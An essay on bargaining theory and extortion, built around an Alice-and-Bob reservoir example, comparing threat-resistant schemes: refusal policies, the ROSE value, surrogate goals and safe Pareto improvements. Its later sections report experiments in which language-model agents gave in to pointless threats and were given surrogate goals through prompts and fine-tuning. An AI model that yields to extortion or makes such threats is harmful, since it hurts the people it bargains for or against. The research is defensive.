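At the reservoir, each party's share under this theory is 5 plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, as long as the result lies on the frontier. A threat therefore raises the threatener's share if it would hurt the other party more than the threatener. Suppose Bob could block Alice's canal, which would lower his payoff by 2 and hers by 4. With both threats in place, the disagreement point is (−5, −8), and Alice's share falls to 6.5. Each party has a reason to keep looking for more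 damaging threats. Diffractor's essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* makes the same complaint about the CoCo value, a related rule for games in which the players can pay each other. Under that rule, a player who acquires a weapon they don't want to use can demand $500 if the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid its use.

### Being hard to reach

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. It also can't influence someone who never receives it. So the common language that lets Alice and Bob write a contract also lets Alice tell Bob exactly what she will do to his fields and what he must give up to prevent it.

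Bob would lose a lot by being unreachable, because he would miss the deal as well as the threat. He gets 2.5 units under extortion and nothing if he and Alice can't talk. Ideally, he would understand offers but not threats.

Partial understanding can be worse than either extreme. Suppose Alice binds herself to flood the farm unless she gets 7.5 units, and Bob gives way if he understands her. If he doesn't, he goes on asking for 5, the deal fails and she opens the gates. We calculate that threatening beats an equal split for her only if he understands more than about 71% of the time:

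| Chance that Bob understands | Alice's average payoff if she threatens | Does she threaten? | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.25 | No | 5 |
| 70% | 4.95 | No | 5 |
| 75% | 5.38 | Yes | 0.38 |
| 90% | 6.65 | Yes | 1.65 |
| 100% | 7.50 | Yes | 2.50 |

Bob is safe from threats as long as Alice expects him to misunderstand them. He does worst when he understands just well enough for threatening him to be worthwhile. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) studies a related problem, in which one player claims resources and the other sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both players know each other's preferences, and noisier observation predicts more conflict.

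### Refusing to pay

Bob could instead make it his policy never to pay. The argument for this comes from functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. An agent that follows the theory chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. If Alice threatens only people she predicts will pay, Bob invites the threat by being someone who pays.

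The argument depends on how well Alice predicts. Suppose she threatens Bob if she expects him to pay and otherwise offers an equal split, and let a be the chance that her prediction is right. His average payoffs are

always pay: 5 − 2.5a

never pay: 5 − 11 × (1 − a)

A refuser who faces an unexpected threat ends up 11 units worse off, because he loses his 5 units of water and then suffers the flood. Never paying is the better policy if a, the probability that she is right, is above about 81%. If she is right 95% of the time, a refuser gets 4.45 units on average and a payer gets 2.63. If she is right 60% of the time, the refuser gets 0.6 and the payer gets 3.5.

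If most farmers pay, Alice might threaten every farmer she meets without trying to predict Bob's response. Bob's policy of refusing would then earn him −6, while a payer gets 2.5. A refuser affects her in the same way as a farmer who can't understand her, so she gains by threatening everyone as long as fewer than about 29% of farmers refuse. Above that share, threatening everyone no longer benefits her, so the refusers protect the payers too.

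Bob could also refuse threats at random, as in Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands. If he refused 30% of threats, Alice would average 4.95 units by threatening him, slightly less than she gets from an equal split. If she threatened him anyway, he would get about 0 on average instead of −6.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an argument that when two parties differ in their ability to predict each other, the worse predictor has the advantage. An AI system might predict a person perfectly while the person cannot predict the AI system. The person can then make a commitment that the AI system can verify, which works like moving first. If Bob is the more predictable party, his refusal is easier to believe than Alice's threat. She would have to convince him some other way, such as by carrying out part of the threat and opening the gates for an hour.

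Carrying out a policy of refusal leaves Bob worse off, even if the policy is well-founded. Once Alice has bound herself to the flood, Bob gets 2.5 by paying and −6 by refusing, and refusing no longer prevents anything. Only an agent that is updateless, or that has some other way to bind itself, would still refuse.

### A bargaining rule that ignores the weapon

Alice and Bob might instead adopt a rule that gives threats no weight. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is an attempt at such a rule for players who can pay each other. It averages the outcomes of two imaginary negotiations, one in which Alice moves first and one in which Bob does.

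Suppose Alice moves first. She commits to an action and assumes that Bob will reply with whatever is best for himself. She then pays him just enough to choose the reply that gives the largest total instead. What she can keep is her extractable surplus:

S(Alice) = largest total given her action − most that Bob could get for himself given her action

She picks the action that makes this as large as possible, and Bob gets the rest of the largest total available, M. Averaging the two negotiations gives

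Alice's value = ½ × [S(Alice) + M − S(Bob)]

In the example with 10 units of water, if Alice moves first, she demands all of it and Bob can get no more than 0, so S(Alice) is 10. If Bob moves first, he demands the 6 units he can use and leaves her 4, so S(Bob) is 6. Since M is 10, Alice's value is 7 and Bob's is 3.

Now suppose Alice floods the farm whatever Bob does. The total falls by 7 and the most that Bob can get falls by 6, so her surplus drops from 10 to 9. If flooding cost her nothing, her surplus would stay at 10. Threatening to flood only if he refuses doesn't help her either. The split stays at 7 and 3 because the rule already assumes that he would accept 0.

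The protection is weaker when Alice's threat is aimed at something that Bob already has. Suppose he owns a pond that holds 5 units, which are worth as much to her as to him. Without the flood, the ROSE value gives her nothing. If she can commit to flooding his farm unless he hands over the pond, he would rather hand it over, because he would lose 6 in the flood. Her surplus rises from 0 to 5 and her value to 2.5, which is also what she gets in Nash's theory. If the flood did ten times as much damage, Nash's theory would give her the whole pond, but the ROSE value would still give her half, because it depends on how much the threat can extract, not on how much harm it would do.

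The proof that the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five reasonable conditions covers only the special case in which one player acts and the other can only pay. In that case, the payer gives the actor just enough to make up for what the actor gives up. This is awkward for a baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away, because she would get about a cent for it. She could avoid this by agreeing on a price before she bought the flour, so the price depends on when the bargaining is taken to begin.

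Alice and Bob would still have to agree to use the rule. Even without threats, it gives Alice 2 units more than the Nash solution does, so Bob has a reason to object. When payments between players aren't possible, a game can also have several ROSE points, and the players would have to bargain over which to use.

### Giving the threatener a harmless target

Bob could also accept that Alice will make threats and try to make them harmless. Tobias Baumann proposed a way to do this in 2017, which he called a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI agent negotiates for Bob. He makes it care about Alice pouring away 1 unit of her own water exactly as much as it cares about the flood. Pouring away water costs her the same as flooding, and the agent responds to either threat in the same way. If it gives way nine times in ten, the averages are:

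| What Alice threatens to do | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flood the farm | 6.65 | 1.65 |
| Pour away her own water | 6.65 | 2.25 |

Bob gains because he loses nothing when she carries out the second threat. A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022.

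*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) compares a surrogate goal with a commitment never to give in. A surrogate goal doesn't hurt the threatener, and Bob doesn't have to work out whether Alice is likely to threaten him. But it works only if Alice believes that his agent really cares about both outcomes equally. Even then she is indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the flood. Bob could discourage that by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this might change how it behaves towards someone who ignores the surrogate goal.

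This defence gains the most from a shared vocabulary, because Alice has to understand the substitute target. If Bob's agent tells her that it minds wasted water, she needs to know whether that includes evaporation, or water that she sells cheaply. A natural latent over records that both can read could settle what counts as wasted water. It wouldn't show how much the agent cares, which Alice must learn in some other way, such as by reading its program.

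Oesterheld and colleagues ran into this problem of meaning when they tested surrogate goals in language models. They used burning money as the substitute target, and some models took the phrase as a metaphor for wasting money until the researchers clarified the prompt. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread rumours about him or to burn an equivalent amount of its own money.

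Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Splitting the task among three separate prompts worked much better. The first detects whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second translates it into the corresponding real threat, and the third asks for a response to the translation. The model that responds never sees the surrogate threat, so it can't reason that nobody would be harmed. Fine-tuning a model to give the same answers to both kinds of threat achieved a slightly closer match but had more side effects. Across 1,216 other scenarios in which somebody might burn money, fine-tuning changed behaviour by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% for the three prompts.

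The experiments used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could only choose whether to give in. The experiments tested only the target of the threat, so they don't show whether a threatener like Alice would understand the substitute or choose it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, take a different route, in which the players commit jointly. They replace a game with a token game, in which players choose symbols and have agreed beforehand what each combination of symbols will make them do. Their example is a game of Chicken in which the second player has an extra action, Concede, that gives 8 to the first player and 0 to the second. Nobody would choose Concede in the original game, but the players can commit to using it and sharing the proceeds:

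| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the players do in the token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

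Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. The two games therefore have the same strategic structure, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people would play them the same way. Both players can then accept the change even if each expects to win the original game, because no outcome is worse for either of them.

The method doesn't always work. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit to burning some of their own payoff, and prove that this sometimes makes an improvement possible. But suppose the reservoir game could end at 5 and 5 or at 7.5 and 2.5. Both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, so changing either would hurt one of the players. If a player's payoffs can only be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, fixing two of them fixes them all, so the flood must stay just as bad. Contracts with an outside party avoid this problem in almost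 every game whose total payoff varies.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code, as in program equilibrium. If their default choices would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. This switch, called renegotiation, works only if both programs include it.

### What would have happened otherwise

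An agent that refuses threats needs a way to tell them from offers. Diffractor's essay suggests asking what the other party would really want to do if talks failed. Closing the gates passes this test, but flooding fails because Alice would commit to it only if she expected Bob to give in. The essay proposes using only fallbacks that neither party would want to deviate from, then dividing the gains equally.

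Another test is whether the act would leave the listener worse off than if the two had never met. The tests don't always agree:

| Statement | Worse for the listener than never meeting? | Would the speaker want to do it once talks had failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice will keep the gates closed unless she gets 7.5 units | No | Yes |
| Alice will flood the farm unless she gets 7.5 units | Yes | No |
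| The same, but a film company will pay Alice 2 for a flood | Yes | Yes |
| Bob will refuse 3.75 units unless he gets 5 | No | No |

The film company example shows how easily Alice could get around the essay's test. A reader of the essay pointed out that if the fallback must be something each party would really choose, agents have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. Alice could look for someone who would pay for the flood, or modify herself to enjoy it.

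In the last row, Bob threatens to turn down water that he wants, which would leave him 3.75 units worse off and Alice 6.25. That is extortion by the definition at the start of this section, although he may only be holding out for what he thinks is fair. If Alice refuses to give in to threats and uses that definition, she will ignore him. If Bob also refuses to give in to threats and regards her demand as one, he will ignore her, and the deal will fail. Similarly, two drivers in Chicken who both refuse to yield to threats can crash if each sees going straight as a legitimate choice but the other's refusal to swerve as a threat.

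The essay's test doesn't settle this case, because it is stable for either driver to go straight while the other swerves. The same reader argued that an agent free to choose its policy might sincerely choose to go straight if bargaining failed, because that policy would get it the best result. Dismissing the choice as a bluff would then be wrong.

Under a third approach, whether a demand is a threat depends on what each agent is entitled to. Suppose the river ran through Bob's land before anyone built the dam. If he has a right to its water, Alice is threatening him when she demands payment to open the gates. If she has instead flooded his farm every spring for 20 years and proposes to stop for 2.5 units, her proposal is an offer compared with what he expects, but extortion if he has a right not to be flooded.

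### Could "threat" be a shared concept?

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss threats, but their conditions suggest how part of the concept could be shared. Suppose that in each of two valleys, Alice floods farmers who have read her demands and refused, but never those who can't receive them. An observer could learn from either record alone that she floods for leverage. If nothing else connects the two records, this fact is a natural latent over them, as Bob's reliability was over his promises, so others who study the records should have a counterpart to it. Capable agents would also have reason to look for it, since any agent that deals with others needs to know which of their acts depend on its own response.

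But the records don't show who had a right to the river, so agents could agree about everything Alice will do and still disagree about whether she is extorting anyone. They also have a motive to disagree, because under a policy of refusing threats, each gains if its own demands count as offers and the other's count as threats. If Alice knows others are studying her records, she can flood a few unreachable farms to make the pattern harder to see.

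Language models provide some evidence that agents can share the outward form of a threat but miss its point. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. They suggested that this happens because people rarely make pointless threats in the text that models learn from. Someone who threatens to do something probably has a reason to think the listener minds.

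Recognizing a threat doesn't settle how to respond to it. In Nash's theory, both parties understand the threats perfectly, and Bob pays. A follower of functional decision theory would recognize the same threat and refuse. An agent with a surrogate goal correctly identifies a harmless threat and then responds as if it were real. Even if Alice and Bob agree that she is extorting him, he needs to know what kind of extortionist she is. If she foresees how he will respond, never paying gets him 5 units and always paying gets him 2.5. If she threatens every farmer she meets, never paying gets him −6.
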